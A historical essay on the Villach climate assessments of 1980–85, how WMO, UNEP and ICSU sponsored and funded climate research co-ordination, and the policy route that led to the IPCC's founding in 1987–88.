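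A sponsor is a body entitled to call a meeting, choose its experts, set its questions and receive its report. Scientists can do some of this themselves. *Carbon dioxide, climate and society* (1978), published before the World Climate Programme existed, contains the proceedings of a meeting at IIASA, the research centre near Vienna that later helped to prepare the Geneva conference. But scientists who organise their own meeting have to find an audience for its conclusions afterwards. The experts at Villach were answering organisations that had asked for advice, had staff to act on it and could call another meeting if the answer was incomplete.

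### The 1980 meeting

WMO's *Joint WMO/ICSU/UNEP Meeting of Experts on the Assessment of the Role of CO2* (1981) is only 29 pages long and was the third publication in the programme's series. The sponsors had chosen the question and, according to Franz, wanted a "carefully prepared scientific assessment" of carbon dioxide to guide their own future work and help them advise nations. The experts therefore had to say what scientists knew and what anyone should do about it.

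They brought reviews of the whole subject: where carbon dioxide came from, how it moved between the air, the oceans and living things, how much the air would hold in future, how that would change the climate, and what the change would mean for ice, ecosystems and economies. The International Science Council describes a small gathering of leading researchers that included physicists, chemists, meteorologists and geographers. Most had studied carbon dioxide as a problem within their own discipline.

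The experts concluded that serious effects were probable enough to justify an international commitment to research, which they wanted to start "as a matter of urgency". They judged it too early to plan how to manage carbon dioxide, because too much of the science was uncertain, so they advised nations to pay for more research. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who took part, recalled decades later that this was the meeting where scientists convinced themselves that the problem was serious. They could believe that and still not know enough to recommend a remedy.

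Few people outside the three organisations saw the report. Bert Bolin, who, according to the International Science Council, chaired the meeting, discussed the report's shortcomings with other participants on the train home. He wanted a wider, deeper and more international analysis. UNEP started one soon afterwards, and the three sponsors agreed to have a second assessment ready in 1985. A group of scientists who had met on their own initiative could have had the same conversation, but they would have had to look for someone willing to organise and pay for the next five years of work.

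### The 1983 meeting and the Stockholm assessment

The sponsors gave the 1983 meeting the narrower question of how sensitive ecosystems and societies were to climate change. The World Climate Programme's plan for this subject had been its least developed in 1979. The sponsors invited biologists and climate modellers. Biologists needed to know what the models could predict before choosing which effects to study, and modellers needed to know which features of the climate mattered most to living things.

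The introduction to the meeting's report, which drew on papers by Bolin and three other climate scientists, also updated the 1980 findings, which had changed very little. Computer models still gave a warming of 1.5 to 4 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the scientists warned that the true range might be wider because the models left out some processes that could strengthen or weaken the effect. They still expected carbon dioxide to reach about 440 parts per million by 2025.

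The main revision was to the estimate of how much carbon dioxide the air had held before industrialisation. Researchers now thought the amount had been lower, so they put the increase since then at 22 to 31 per cent. The Geneva experts had spoken of about 15 per cent in a century. By the formula for doubling, with S at 3 °C, a 15 per cent increase eventually causes about 0.6 °C of warming, and an increase of 22 to 31 per cent causes about 0.9 to 1.2 °C. Most of that difference came from the lower starting point, not from a sudden rise in the gas. The participants nevertheless recommended only further work on impacts, the subject the sponsors had asked them to discuss.

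Work on the larger assessment had already begun in 1982 at the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm, under Bolin's direction and mostly with UNEP's money. ICSU's Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), founded in 1969, published it in 1986 as *The Greenhouse Effect, Climatic Change, and Ecosystems*. Its editors explained that most earlier assessments had come from national groups, especially in the United States. They thought a worldwide problem needed an international assessment, which could serve as a basis for discussion and "possibly, at some stage" for a plan of action.

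The assessment's main findings were as follows:

- Carbon dioxide had risen from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 343 in 1984, and human activities could account for the increase.
- Carbon dioxide alone might double by about 2050 if energy use grew quickly, but not until after 2100 if it grew slowly.
- Other greenhouse gases, together with fine particles in the air, would add about half as much warming as carbon dioxide.
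- All the gases together might have the effect of a doubling as early as the 2020s.
- A doubling would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 5.5 °C, and the sea might rise by 20 to 165 centimetres.

The editors compared the possible warming with the change in climate since the last ice age. But they admitted that scientists understood little about how the other gases moved through the environment, and called the data "inadequate as a basis for policy decisions" on limiting them. Information on how farming and forests would respond at different latitudes was also poor.

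The participants in the 1985 meeting received these conclusions as their scientific background. The Geneva working groups had to work out the science in a few half-day sessions, whereas the main scientific work for this meeting had taken about three years. The organisers set aside only one day to present and debate the findings, which left more of the week for discussing their implications.

### October 1985

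The first meeting, in 1980, dealt with carbon dioxide alone. The sponsors then widened the question to include other greenhouse gases, which are mentioned in the full title of WMO's *Report of the International Conference* (1986). James Bruce, who headed Canada's weather and atmospheric service, chaired the conference, which ran from 9 to 15 October. In a later preface, the IPCC described it as the point when the three organisations' joint work on climate "reached a decision stage".

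The 89 participants came from 29 countries, both rich and poor. Franz explains that WMO and UNEP were likely to select government scientists or people with government contracts, while ICSU mostly picked academics. All came in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them, in Bruce's words, to "shed their national policy perspectives". Maunder, in *Villach and climate change*, recalls attending as the only New Zealander, as an expert and not on behalf of an employer or government.

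Because the participants attended in a personal capacity, nobody had to clear a sentence with a ministry before agreeing to it. With national delegations, a single reluctant country could have held up the conclusions or insisted on weaker ones. The participants were still not independent in every respect, since government scientists had jobs to return to and the sponsors could choose people whose views they knew.

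Bruce defined the task as a consensus statement on the science, followed by "sound recommendations for action by countries and by international agencies". The sponsors' representatives said in their opening speeches what they wanted. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP urged the experts to recommend an international co-ordinating committee on greenhouse gases, and to encourage a wider debate on the costs and benefits of a radical move away from fossil fuels. James Dooge, speaking for ICSU, hoped for guidelines that would help governments develop policies. Donald Smith of WMO asked only for a clear account of current knowledge that policymakers could use, and advice on further research.

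All Our Yesterdays' *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025) reproduces the three general conclusions that open the statement. First, the experts wrote that people planning dams, irrigation, farmland, coastal defences and energy supply were assuming that the past climate was a reliable guide to the future, which was "no longer a good assumption". Second, they linked climate change to acid rain and the ozone layer, since burning less coal and oil would also help with acid rain, and releasing fewer chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from refrigerators and spray cans would also help to protect ozone. Third, they wrote that some warming now appeared inevitable, but that government policies on energy and emissions could "profoundly" affect how fast and how far it went.

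The experts' recommendations were bolder than those of 1980, though still fairly general. They said governments should take the findings into account in their policies on development and emissions control. The three sponsors should set up a small task force on greenhouse gases, ensure that experts reassessed the science periodically and, if they thought it necessary, begin considering a global convention. The experts set no emissions target. Tom Wigley, one of the climate scientists whose work had informed the 1983 report, later called Villach a "waffly non-event", according to the science journalist Fred Pearce, quoted in All Our Yesterdays.

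Accounts differ on how firmly the experts worded their main warning, that the first half of the 21st century might bring a temperature rise "greater than any in man's history". Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, quotes them as writing that such a rise "would occur". The American Institute of Physics's history of climate science has "could occur", while the German environment agency's summary, *Villach Konferenz*, has a phrase meaning that people should expect it. "Could" better fits the caution elsewhere in the text, where the experts wrote that the warming observed so far was consistent with the increase in greenhouse gases, but that they could not attribute it to the gases alone with scientific rigour.

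WMO published the report in 1986 under the World Climate Programme's name. At 78 pages, it is much shorter than the SCOPE volume, which appears to be the 500-page conference report that AIP credits to Bolin. WMO's description of the publication commended the recommendations to "national decision makers", but nobody campaigned to publicise them. AIP records that the press took no notice, and Bruce told Franz that WMO and UNEP mainly used the report internally.

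This internal use still mattered because the experts had addressed several of their recommendations to the sponsors, who could carry them out without waiting for governments or newspapers. By July 1986 the three organisations had created the task force, named the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Potter (1986), in *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU*, wrote that its purpose was to ensure adequate follow-up of the Villach recommendations. Potter directed WMO's World Climate Programme department, so the person reporting on the follow-up was a full-time official of one of the sponsors.

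### How much the findings had changed

Many accounts say that scientists first reached a consensus on global warming at Villach in 1985. Franz tested this claim by comparing the assessments and found that the scientific conclusions had barely changed, while the policy conclusions had changed a good deal. The table gives the main results. The sea-level estimates Franz reports come only from the two later assessments.

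| Assessment | Eventual warming from a doubling | When | Sea-level rise | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villach, 1980 | 1.5–4.5 °C | Somewhat sooner than SCOPE's estimate for carbon dioxide alone | — | More research; too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide |
| Villach, 1983 | 1.5–4 °C, perhaps a wider range | Carbon dioxide up by about 70 per cent by 2025 | — | More work on impacts |
| SCOPE assessment | 1.5–5.5 °C | Carbon dioxide alone: about 2050 at the earliest; all gases: possibly the 2020s | 20–165 cm | Too little data for policy on the other gases |
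| Villach, 1985 | 1.5–4.5 °C | All gases: as early as 2030 | 20–140 cm | Take warming into account in policy; consider a convention if necessary |

The 1985 range for warming is the same as the Charney panel's in 1979. The Stockholm group had widened the uncertainty, and expected carbon dioxide to increase more slowly than the 1980 meeting had. The conference removed the top degree from the group's range for warming and 25 centimetres from its highest estimate of sea-level rise. It was also more careful than the SCOPE report about attributing the observed warming to human activity. So greater alarm about the size of the effect does not explain why the experts became bolder on policy.

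Franz does credit SCOPE and the conference with being the first to state that doubling carbon dioxide would cause "substantial warming" and to attribute its increase to people. The second claim is hard to accept, because the Geneva experts had already made that attribution in their 1979 Declaration. Methods had improved since then, and scientists reported similar numbers with more confidence. That added confidence may have mattered to people deciding whether to give advice, even though it does not show up in a comparison of ranges.

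The date is the one finding that seems to have changed dramatically. In 1980 and 1983 the experts had counted only carbon dioxide, and the effect of including other gases is easy to reproduce. If carbon dioxide was 70 per cent above its pre-industrial level in 2025, as the 1983 meeting expected, it would by then have about three-quarters of the effect of a doubling, because log₂(1.7) is about 0.77. SCOPE's estimate was that the other gases added half as much again. If that share stayed the same, the total would be

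0.77 × 1.5 ≈ 1.15

or slightly more than one doubling. The 1983 figure was uncertain by 20 percentage points either way, which gives a total between about 0.9 and 1.4. An equivalent doubling around 2030 therefore required no new estimate of how sensitive the climate was, and no faster growth in carbon dioxide. The experts were adding up more gases.

The date was also easy to misunderstand. The experts gave 2030 as the earliest likely time for the equivalent doubling, but Bolin later wrote that scientists now expected it "by about 2030". The Earth would not have warmed by the full amount when the doubling arrived, since the oceans take decades to warm. In 1986 Potter wrote that the temperature could rise by 1.5 to 4.5 °C by the middle of the next century, but the conference had given that range for the eventual warming.

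### Whether the sponsors explain the new advice

Franz's first explanation for the change in advice is the sponsors. An international group working in a personal capacity could consider the world as a whole, without asking which policy would suit one country or whether a national parliament would accept it. By contrast, the US National Research Council's *Changing Climate*, published in 1983, two years before the conference, drew on much the same science but recommended research instead of early action on fossil fuels.

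The committee's national mandate clearly affected its work. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in his contribution to the report that the study concentrated on carbon dioxide because Congress had authorised it in a law about carbon-intensive fuels, and the Department of Energy was managing most of the research. People therefore usually thought of the problem as one of managing energy. The report also expressed doubt that the major powers would ever agree on a policy. It identified few successful environmental agreements among many nations, and no clear reason for the Soviet Union to join one on carbon dioxide.

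But two other assessments count against a simple link between international sponsors and bold advice. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also published a nationally sponsored report in 1983. Agrawala describes it as dramatically different from the Research Council's, warning of potentially catastrophic consequences if climate change went unchecked. And in 1980 WMO, UNEP and ICSU brought international experts to Villach and asked them for advice to nations, but the experts recommended more research. Sponsorship by the three organisations was therefore not enough to produce the advice of 1985.

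There is a stronger case that a particular sponsor's aims matter. The EPA was responsible for controlling pollution and the Department of Energy for energy supply, and the tone of each American report suited the agency behind it. UNEP's position had changed since 1980. Agrawala notes that UNEP's long-range plan of 1985 already called for a climate convention. Tolba then asked the experts at Villach for a co-ordinating committee, and they recommended a task force and, if necessary, a convention, which was close to what UNEP had hoped for.

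This need not mean that UNEP dictated the result. Bruce remembered very little dissent over the science, and the experts made the convention conditional and did not ask for the radical move away from fossil fuels that Tolba had wanted debated. But a sponsor that chooses the participants and sets the question has some influence over the answer, and critics can use this against the report. Officials from the US Department of Energy attended the conference and thought the science too uncertain for such a strong statement. Franz's interviewees disagreed about how openly the officials objected at Villach. At home, the officials complained loudly that the group was not representative enough to set the terms for international action.

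The arrangement at Villach limited the influence of any one national agency. In Washington, the Department of Energy managed much of the research and was one of the main audiences for the results. At Villach, its officials were a few of the 89 participants and could not stop the others from agreeing on a text. Sponsorship therefore helps explain why the experts could give such advice, but it explains less well why they wanted to give it in 1985 and not five years earlier.

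### The other gases and the people who heard about them

Bruce recalled that the role of the other gases was "the biggest buzz of the conference". An influential 1985 paper by the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan and colleagues had reached the Stockholm group near the end of its work. It provided strong evidence that methane, nitrous oxide, CFCs, ozone and other gases could together become about as important as carbon dioxide. Bolin thought the issue suddenly became much more urgent. Jill Jäger, an environmental scientist who helped edit the SCOPE volume and attended the conference, described a moment of realising that large changes might come within 30 to 50 years, during the participants' own lifetimes.

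Speakers at the conference treated the finding as new. Tolba announced the earlier date, and Smith told participants that scientists had detected nearly 290 man-made substances in the lower atmosphere that might add to the warming. But the basic idea had been in scientific papers since 1975, and the working group on human influence had discussed it at Geneva in 1979. The 1983 Research Council report also covered it and suggested that countries might find it easier to agree on these gases than on carbon dioxide, though it still advised caution. Ramanathan's paper made the evidence stronger and better known, but someone who had followed the subject closely had less reason to be surprised than the recollections suggest.

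The finding probably had more effect because of who attended. Besides climate scientists, the sponsors had invited biologists, engineers and government scientists who had done little work on climate. The earlier date was news to many of them. Some were also responsible for practical decisions, or worked with people who were. An Alberta official had asked Bruce whether the government was throwing "good money after bad" by rescuing farms from drought if the region was going to be dry in future. Franz suggests that questions like this led the group to begin its statement with dams, farms and coasts instead of atmospheric physics.

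Engineers can use a wide range of estimates that research scientists may not find useful. Someone designing a sea wall has to choose a height now, even if the sea might rise by anywhere from 20 to 140 centimetres. Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer who joined the discussions soon after the 1985 meeting, realised that even the lowest estimates would transform his profession, so he saw no need to narrow the range before acting on it.

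The science alone could not settle what to do. The climatologist Stephen Schneider told US senators in 1988 that taking action was a value judgement that depended on whether people feared rapid change more than the cost of insuring against it. Scientists who agreed about the range of warming could therefore reasonably give different advice. The 1985 participants seem to have put more weight on the danger of waiting, partly because the earlier date brought it closer and partly because more of them had to plan for it.

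Pearce asked whether Villach's success was due to "atmospheric chemistry or personal chemistry", in an article that All Our Yesterdays' *April 8, 1995* (2026) quotes. In Franz's account the two are hard to separate, because the news about the gases needed an audience that had not heard it. The sponsors contributed by choosing that audience, but there is no sign that they planned the effect. The 1980 meeting had also covered several disciplines, and nobody could have known in 1982 that Ramanathan's paper would arrive just before the conference.

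### The ozone convention and Thomas Malone

In March 1985, seven months before the conference, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and scientists had warned that CFCs could destroy it. The convention did not require countries to reduce CFCs, and AIP calls it a toothless expression of hopes. But it gave governments a framework for adding firm commitments later, and it showed that they could reach an agreement about a danger that was still largely a prediction.

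UNEP had organised the negotiations, and its officials wanted to continue in that role. Peter Usher, who represented UNEP in them, told Franz that the organisation had found a niche as a broker of conventions. The link with climate was also practical, because CFCs both damage ozone and trap heat. A paper for UNEP's ozone work described plans for a joint conference with the EPA on ozone and climate change. At Villach, nearly everyone who made a formal speech mentioned the connection between climate and other environmental problems, especially ozone.

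Some accounts credit the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica with giving atmospheric scientists the credibility they needed. The discovery is a more convincing explanation of how people received the Villach statement than of why the experts wrote it. In 1986 Potter listed the dramatic losses of Antarctic ozone among the results scientists had presented since the conference, and said these results made the conference's concerns more urgent. The convention, by contrast, was already in place when the experts met.

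Thomas Malone, who had helped bring ICSU into GARP two decades earlier, is the clearest example of a change of position. Franz identifies him as chairman of the 1983 Research Council report. In 1984 Malone was still advising the US Congress to respond with "caution not panic". In closing remarks at Villach a year later, he called for work to begin on a convention covering greenhouse gases, climate change and energy, and openly described this as a reversal.

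Malone called the contribution of the other gases a surprise and the most important development of the previous decade. Franz points out that this cannot be the whole reason, since the 1983 report had included those gases. Malone also mentioned better climate models, more attention to ecosystems and a growing awareness that human activities could change the whole planet, of which the ozone agreement was a sign. In 1983 the Research Council had listed the ozone layer among the problems on which countries would need decades to make even modest progress, but they had a convention less than two years later.

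Sponsorship may not explain why Malone, who had given cautious advice to a national legislature, gave bolder advice at an international meeting. The ozone convention was adopted between the two occasions, and he had also had another year to consider the evidence. The convention showed that countries could co-operate, which removed one of the strongest objections in the 1983 report. UNEP had brokered the convention, so even this explanation involves one of the three sponsors, although the ozone negotiations were separate from the World Climate Programme.

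## The budget: what the programme paid for and what it did not

The World Climate Programme spent its own money mainly on co-ordination. The sponsors of the Villach meetings had to pay for travel, staff and reports. The research cost much more, but national governments, through their weather services, universities and research agencies, had already paid for most of the measurements and computer models that the experts discussed.

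### Who paid for the research

GARP's largest undertaking, the Global Weather Experiment, ran from December 1978 to November 1979 on this principle. Almost all of WMO's members took part through their ordinary weather stations, and 67 countries provided something extra. The Executive Office of the President's *World Weather Program* (1980), a plan sent to the US Congress, lists many of these contributions. Eight countries supplied the drifting buoys, and 14 agreed to release them in the southern oceans. The Soviet Union provided 13 of the roughly 40 ships that measured winds over the tropics, and the United States provided six. US Air Force planes dropped instruments by parachute over the Pacific and the Atlantic. The Netherlands processed the recordings from airliners, and Finland agreed to process the ships' measurements.

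Exceptions included a new wind-finding system, which WMO supplied to most of the ships. UNEP, the United Nations Development Programme, Saudi Arabia and the United States shared the cost.

Fieldwork for the World Climate Research Programme followed the same pattern. Morel (1994), in *WMO-ICSU-IOC World Climate Research Programme*, described a study of the western equatorial Pacific involving institutions from 14 countries. They kept research ships on station for 700 days, flew 125 flights and made 12,000 atmospheric soundings.

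National money did not always cover the plans. For the World Ocean Circulation Experiment, a survey of all the oceans in the 1990s, it was hard to find enough floats, surface drifters and current meters. Morel, who directed the research programme, expected shortages of all three but thought the most important measurements would go ahead. The committee's ranking of priorities gave countries a basis for deciding what to leave out. The programme could not buy the missing instruments itself. When a US co-operative project in the North Pacific ended, Morel could only report that an important series of ocean measurements was now in danger.

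### WMO's climate budget in 1980

WMO paid for its share of the climate programme from its members' compulsory contributions. Congress set a spending ceiling for each four-year period, and the Executive Committee approved each year's budget within it. The ceiling for 1980–83 was $74.4 million. The UN General Assembly's *Coordination administrative et budgétaire entre l'Organisation des Nations Unies et les institutions* (1979), a review of the UN agencies' budgets, gives WMO's budget for 1980 as $17,495,000. That budget included a new item of $728,000 for world climate, about 4 per cent of the total. The World Weather Watch received about three and a half times as much.

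Some of the $728,000 was probably transferred from other parts of WMO's budget. In the same year, the budget for research and development fell by about $690,000 and the budget for applications of meteorology by about $373,000. Both had covered subjects that now belonged to the climate programme. The review does not explain the cuts.

The sum was also small compared with WMO's ordinary financial risks. WMO kept its budget in dollars but spent about 90 per cent of it in Swiss francs. In 1979 the dollar was so weak that the Executive Committee had to approve another $802,000 for salaries, more than the whole climate item for the following year. Around the same time, one of the largest member states was temporarily unable to pay its contribution, and WMO ran seriously short of cash. Congress responded by increasing the working capital fund from $2 million to $2.5 million and allowing the Secretary-General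 to borrow for short periods. WMO's income was therefore dependable mainly in that members owed the money and WMO had ways to cope when it came late.

UNEP's Environment Fund, which relied on voluntary contributions, was less certain. UNEP's *Report of the Governing Council on the work of its ninth session* (1981) describes a discussion of how to raise more money for environmental problems in developing countries. Sweden proposed a "special window" in the fund, but the Council put off its answer until the following year. Figures for what UNEP and ICSU spent on the climate programme in the early 1980s are hard to find, so WMO's $728,000 is only part of the total.

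In its *Proposal for a multiannual research programme in the field of climatology* (1978), the European Commission asked for up to 8 million units of account, the European Community's accounting currency, for 1979–83, an average of 1.6 million a year. One unit was worth rather more than a dollar, so the yearly average was well over twice WMO's climate budget for 1980.

The Commission's money was for research contracts and co-ordination. Scientists would reconstruct past climates, improve computer models, and study the build-up of carbon dioxide and the effects of climate on land, water and energy use. Under the cost-sharing contracts, research organisations would pay part of the cost themselves, so the full value of the work would exceed 8 million units. The Commission wanted to compare existing national projects before signing any contracts, to avoid paying for the same work twice.

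### The Joint Climate Research Fund

The sponsors of the World Climate Research Programme pay for its co-ordination through an account at WMO called the Joint Climate Research Fund. An annex to the programme's 1993 agreement sets out the fund's rules. Every two years the Joint Scientific Committee draws up a budget for the governing bodies of all three sponsors to approve. The sponsors normally pay equal amounts. If their governing bodies approve different amounts, the lowest applies to all three, though any sponsor may pay more without obliging the others to match it.

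An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that one sponsor approves $300,000 for the next two years, another $250,000 and the third $200,000. Each then owes $200,000, and the agreed total is $600,000. If the most generous sponsor still wants to pay the full $300,000, it can add the remaining $100,000 voluntarily, and the fund receives $700,000. In symbols,

T = 3 × min(a₁, a₂, a₃) + V

where T is the fund's income from the sponsors, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the amounts they approve, and V is the total of any voluntary extras.

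The rule protects the poorest sponsor, which never has to pay more than its governing body has approved. It also means that one sponsor's cut can shrink the fund by more than that sponsor saves. If the third sponsor in the example reduced its contribution from $200,000 to $150,000, it would save $50,000, but the agreed total would fall by $150,000. The other two could make up the loss only by volunteering extra money. A sponsor that paid extra gained no formal advantage in choosing the committee.

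Several other rules helped to keep the work going:

- Money left over at the end of two years stays in the fund for the next budget.
- WMO normally pays for administrative services and other indirect costs from its regular budget.
- The fund can accept grants from outside bodies for work that fits the sponsors' aims, and these add to the agreed budget.
- WMO's Secretary-General authorises all payments, but has to follow the committee's recommendations and any relevant decisions by the sponsors.

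The firm evidence for all these rules dates from 1993. Equal contributions probably go back to the 1980 agreement, given its emphasis on equality between WMO and ICSU. The rules on the lowest approved amount, unspent balances and WMO's overheads may be as old, but that is less certain.

### What the sponsors paid in practice

According to Morel's 1994 report, the three sponsors each contributed an equal $200,000 a year. WMO also paid more than 2 million Swiss francs on its own, over twice the three equal shares combined at the exchange rates of the time. The sponsors were formally equal, but the programme could not have maintained that level of staff and meetings without WMO's extra money.

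The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission paid only $100,000 in 1993, its first year as a sponsor. The rule on the lowest amount did not help with this kind of shortfall, because it applied to what a sponsor approved, not to what it paid. Morel asked the Executive Council to make sure the commission kept its commitment in future.

The commission's annual contribution later rose to $250,000, but the commission again fell behind on its payments. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Background, progress, and future directions for the WMO-IOC-ICSU World Climate Research Programme* (2005) explains that the commission's recent payments had come from a US donation with no conditions attached. The donation now had to go to specified purposes. The commission had therefore relied partly on US money to remain a regular sponsor.

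The same document contains a detailed budget for 2004–05. Prices and the programme had changed a good deal since 1980, so the figures cannot be used for the first years, but they show what co-ordination money pays for.

| Item, 2004–05 | Swiss francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, including temporary staff | 3,304,900 | 61% |
| The committee's activities and running the staff office | 319,900 | 6% |
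| Climate modelling | 277,200 | 5% |
| Four research projects | 1,334,000 | 25% |
| Joint activities with other programmes | 140,400 | 3% |
| Total | 5,376,400 | 100% |

The total budget was equivalent to about $4.1 million over two years. WMO was due to contribute 73 per cent of it, ICSU 15 per cent and the oceanographic commission 12 per cent. Salaries were the largest cost, even though the central staff amounted to fewer than eight full-time posts.

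The fund's money for research projects supported meetings of the projects' steering groups, smaller expert meetings and scientific conferences, so the amounts do not show the cost of the research itself. The project on energy and water in the atmosphere received the most, but only about $173,000 a year.

The sponsors' support has since fallen sharply. In a later paper on its income, WCRP put the oceanographic commission's contribution at about 20 per cent of its level up to the early 2000s, and WMO's at about 30 per cent. WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* forecasts an income of 950,000 francs for 2026 in the best case and 381,000 in the worst. Most of the difference is a possible 457,000 francs from the US Global Change Research Program, which would provide nearly half the programme's income in the best case and nothing in the worst.

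### The 1982–85 assessment

A different group funded the Stockholm assessment. UNEP paid most of the cost, and WMO, ICSU's environment committee SCOPE, the World Resources Institute in Washington and Swedish bodies also contributed. According to UNEP's *Related Activities to the Work of the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone* (1986), UNEP supported research after the 1980 Villach meeting through projects at IIASA and the International Meteorological Institute in Sweden. The Austrian government supported the 1985 meeting.

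UNEP could afford to be the main funder because Bolin's group relied on published research and did not need its own ships or satellites. The group mainly needed experienced scientists with enough time to compare the evidence.

The participants at Villach in 1985 asked governments and funding agencies, rather than the sponsors, to increase their support for the research that was still missing. They gave priority to the World Climate Research Programme, ICSU's planned programme on global change and national climate research. They particularly wanted better models of the oceans, clouds and land surfaces, and long-term monitoring of greenhouse gases, the sun's output and sea level. They also asked for immediate studies of what governments could do to prevent climate change or adapt to it. UNEP took up some of the cheaper requests, including regional studies of this kind and a teaching kit for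 schools.

WMO's $728,000 would have paid for little research. The European Commission wanted more than twice that amount each year just to supplement existing work in one region. But it was enough to make a difference to co-ordination, because it helped to pay for permanent officials. UNEP's money gave Bolin's group time to work between Villach assessments. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases had no budget of its own, so it could not count on having permanent officials or time for such work.

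## The route to governments: from the 1985 report to the IPCC

The 1985 Villach conference had sponsors, and officials to follow it up, but no government had to read its report. The report needed a route to governments, a regular procedure for bringing expert findings to a body where states must consider them and can decide. WMO's procedure was slow but dependable. A subject went on the agenda of Congress or the Executive Council, the delegates passed a resolution, and they could require the Secretary-General to report back at a later session.

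Publicity can make voters and politicians anxious about a finding without bringing it before an intergovernmental body. Franz gives an example from West Germany. The climatologist Egon Degens attended the Villach conference and then joined discussions at the German Physical Society, which had been studying climate change since the early 1980s. The society warned of a "climate catastrophe" in November 1985 and held a press conference on the warning in January 1986. The coverage included images of cracked earth and of the North Sea flooding Cologne Cathedral. A parliamentary commission later called for immediate preventive action, and the Bundestag agreed. The campaign changed the debate in West Germany, but no other government had to respond to it.

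Personal influence means someone who knows the finding persuades someone in power. It can be quick, but it depends on who happens to know whom.

The Villach participants had recommended distributing the conference documents widely, but Franz found that their leaders made no effort to do so. The report remained mainly an internal paper, so its effect on governments at first depended on what WMO and UNEP did with it.

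### Tolba's letter and the dispute in Washington

Mostafa Tolba of UNEP wanted a climate convention like the one on ozone. After Villach he began consulting WMO and ICSU about it, and he wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act. The letter went to the Policy Board of the National Climate Program, where the federal agencies with an interest in climate had to agree on a reply. Congress had created the board and a National Climate Program Office in its 1978 climate law.

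*Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), by the American officials Hecht and Tirpak, describes the debate that followed. Both worked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they wrote it, and Hecht had earlier been at the Program Office, so they were not neutral observers. They recall that most agencies opposed negotiating a convention. Senior officials thought the evidence for global warming was too inconsistent and incomplete to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report.

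The complaint was odd if taken literally, since many of the participants worked for governments. But they attended in a personal capacity, so no government had to defend their conclusions. Agrawala suspects that rivalry also played a part. The department was preparing its own climate assessment during the Villach series, and the two projects competed for many of the same scientists. Its officials had tried to promote their assessment at Villach, with limited success. The objection may still have been sincere, since a department responsible for energy supply had good reason to care who assessed the evidence against fossil fuels.

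The EPA and the State Department, allies since the ozone negotiations, supported a convention. They suggested that governments might first prepare their own international scientific assessment. As a compromise, the board proposed "an intergovernmental mechanism" to do this. Agencies that disagreed about almost everything else could accept the proposal for different reasons. Some officials saw it as a way to "buy time" before any serious decision. Others thought an assessment would help countries reach agreement, as they believed one had on ozone.

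Both groups were partly right. Negotiations for a climate convention did not begin until 1991, about five years after the board's debate. But Hecht and Tirpak credit the IPCC's first scientific report with starting the process that led to the negotiations.

Doing nothing was becoming harder. In June 1986 a group of senators, including Al Gore, wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences asking for a review of the science. Hecht and Tirpak describe the senators as "deeply disturbed" by published reports on carbon dioxide.

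The Americans also had to decide which organisation should run the assessment. WMO was the natural choice for climate science but had little expertise in policy, so there was a case for including UNEP. However, Tolba had alienated several of Washington's Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and US officials did not want him to control climate negotiations as he had those talks. They proposed that WMO and UNEP run the assessment jointly. Agrawala reports that some people at WMO were equally keen to keep Tolba from "capturing" the subject.

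The Policy Board is a good example of a national climate office that could receive an international message and answer it. The World Climate Programme was not responsible for the board, because the American law was older than the programme. In March 1987 a new committee on earth sciences replaced the board as the main body through which federal agencies co-ordinated advice on the subject.

### Six weeks in 1987

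The American proposal reached WMO's secretariat in time for the Tenth World Meteorological Congress, which met in Geneva from 4 to 28 May 1987, according to the United Nations' *World Meteorological Organization (WMO)* (1987). Congress met every four years, and this session was due regardless of the proposal. WMO's Executive Council met soon after Congress closed, and UNEP's Governing Council took its decision in June. All three bodies dealt with the proposal within about six weeks.

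| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 1987 | WMO Congress, Resolution 9 | Asked the Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases |
| Early June 1987 | WMO Executive Council | Asked the Secretary-General to set up, with the head of UNEP, an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the size, timing and effects of climate change |
| 17 June 1987 | UNEP Governing Council, decision 14/20 | Urged Tolba to respond positively to WMO and report back at the next regular session |
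| 1988 | WMO Executive Council, Resolution 4 | Agreed to establish the IPCC, which would report to the governing bodies of both organisations |

The delegates in May approved the American idea, and Zillman writes that many of them also asked WMO for authoritative information on how far people were changing the climate. The Villach experts had recommended that the three sponsors arrange periodic assessments. Congress agreed, but it wanted governments to guide the assessments instead of leaving them entirely to scientists acting in a personal capacity.

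It is not quite clear which body first asked for something "intergovernmental". The word appears in the Executive Council's request but not in the passage that Agrawala quotes from Resolution 9. In UNEP's *Global climate change* (1987), however, the Governing Council attributed the request for an intergovernmental mechanism to Congress. The idea may already have been in the summary of debates that WMO keeps alongside the resolutions, and that would fit Zillman's account. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* (2022) dates the Executive Council's request to May. Agrawala's date of early June is more likely, because he puts the request a week after the resolution and Congress did not close until 28 May.

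UNEP's place in the World Climate Programme helped it to join in. In its decision, the Governing Council based UNEP's claim to a role partly on its "lead responsibility" for the programme's impact studies, and told Tolba to keep UNEP active and influential there. It also asked him to report on the full range of possible responses by governments, including ways of slowing climate change, as well as on the new mechanism. WMO's Executive Council had not yet put responses on the mechanism's agenda.

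At each step the delegates recorded what others had already decided. WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), the text of Resolution 4, begins by listing earlier decisions by the UN General Assembly, Congress, the Executive Council and UNEP. Such lists were useful because all of WMO's members belong to Congress, so a government that wanted to stop the panel in 1988 would have had to argue against a course that Congress had taken a year earlier. This series of decisions had begun well before the Toronto conference and the hot summer of 1988, which some accounts credit with producing the IPCC.

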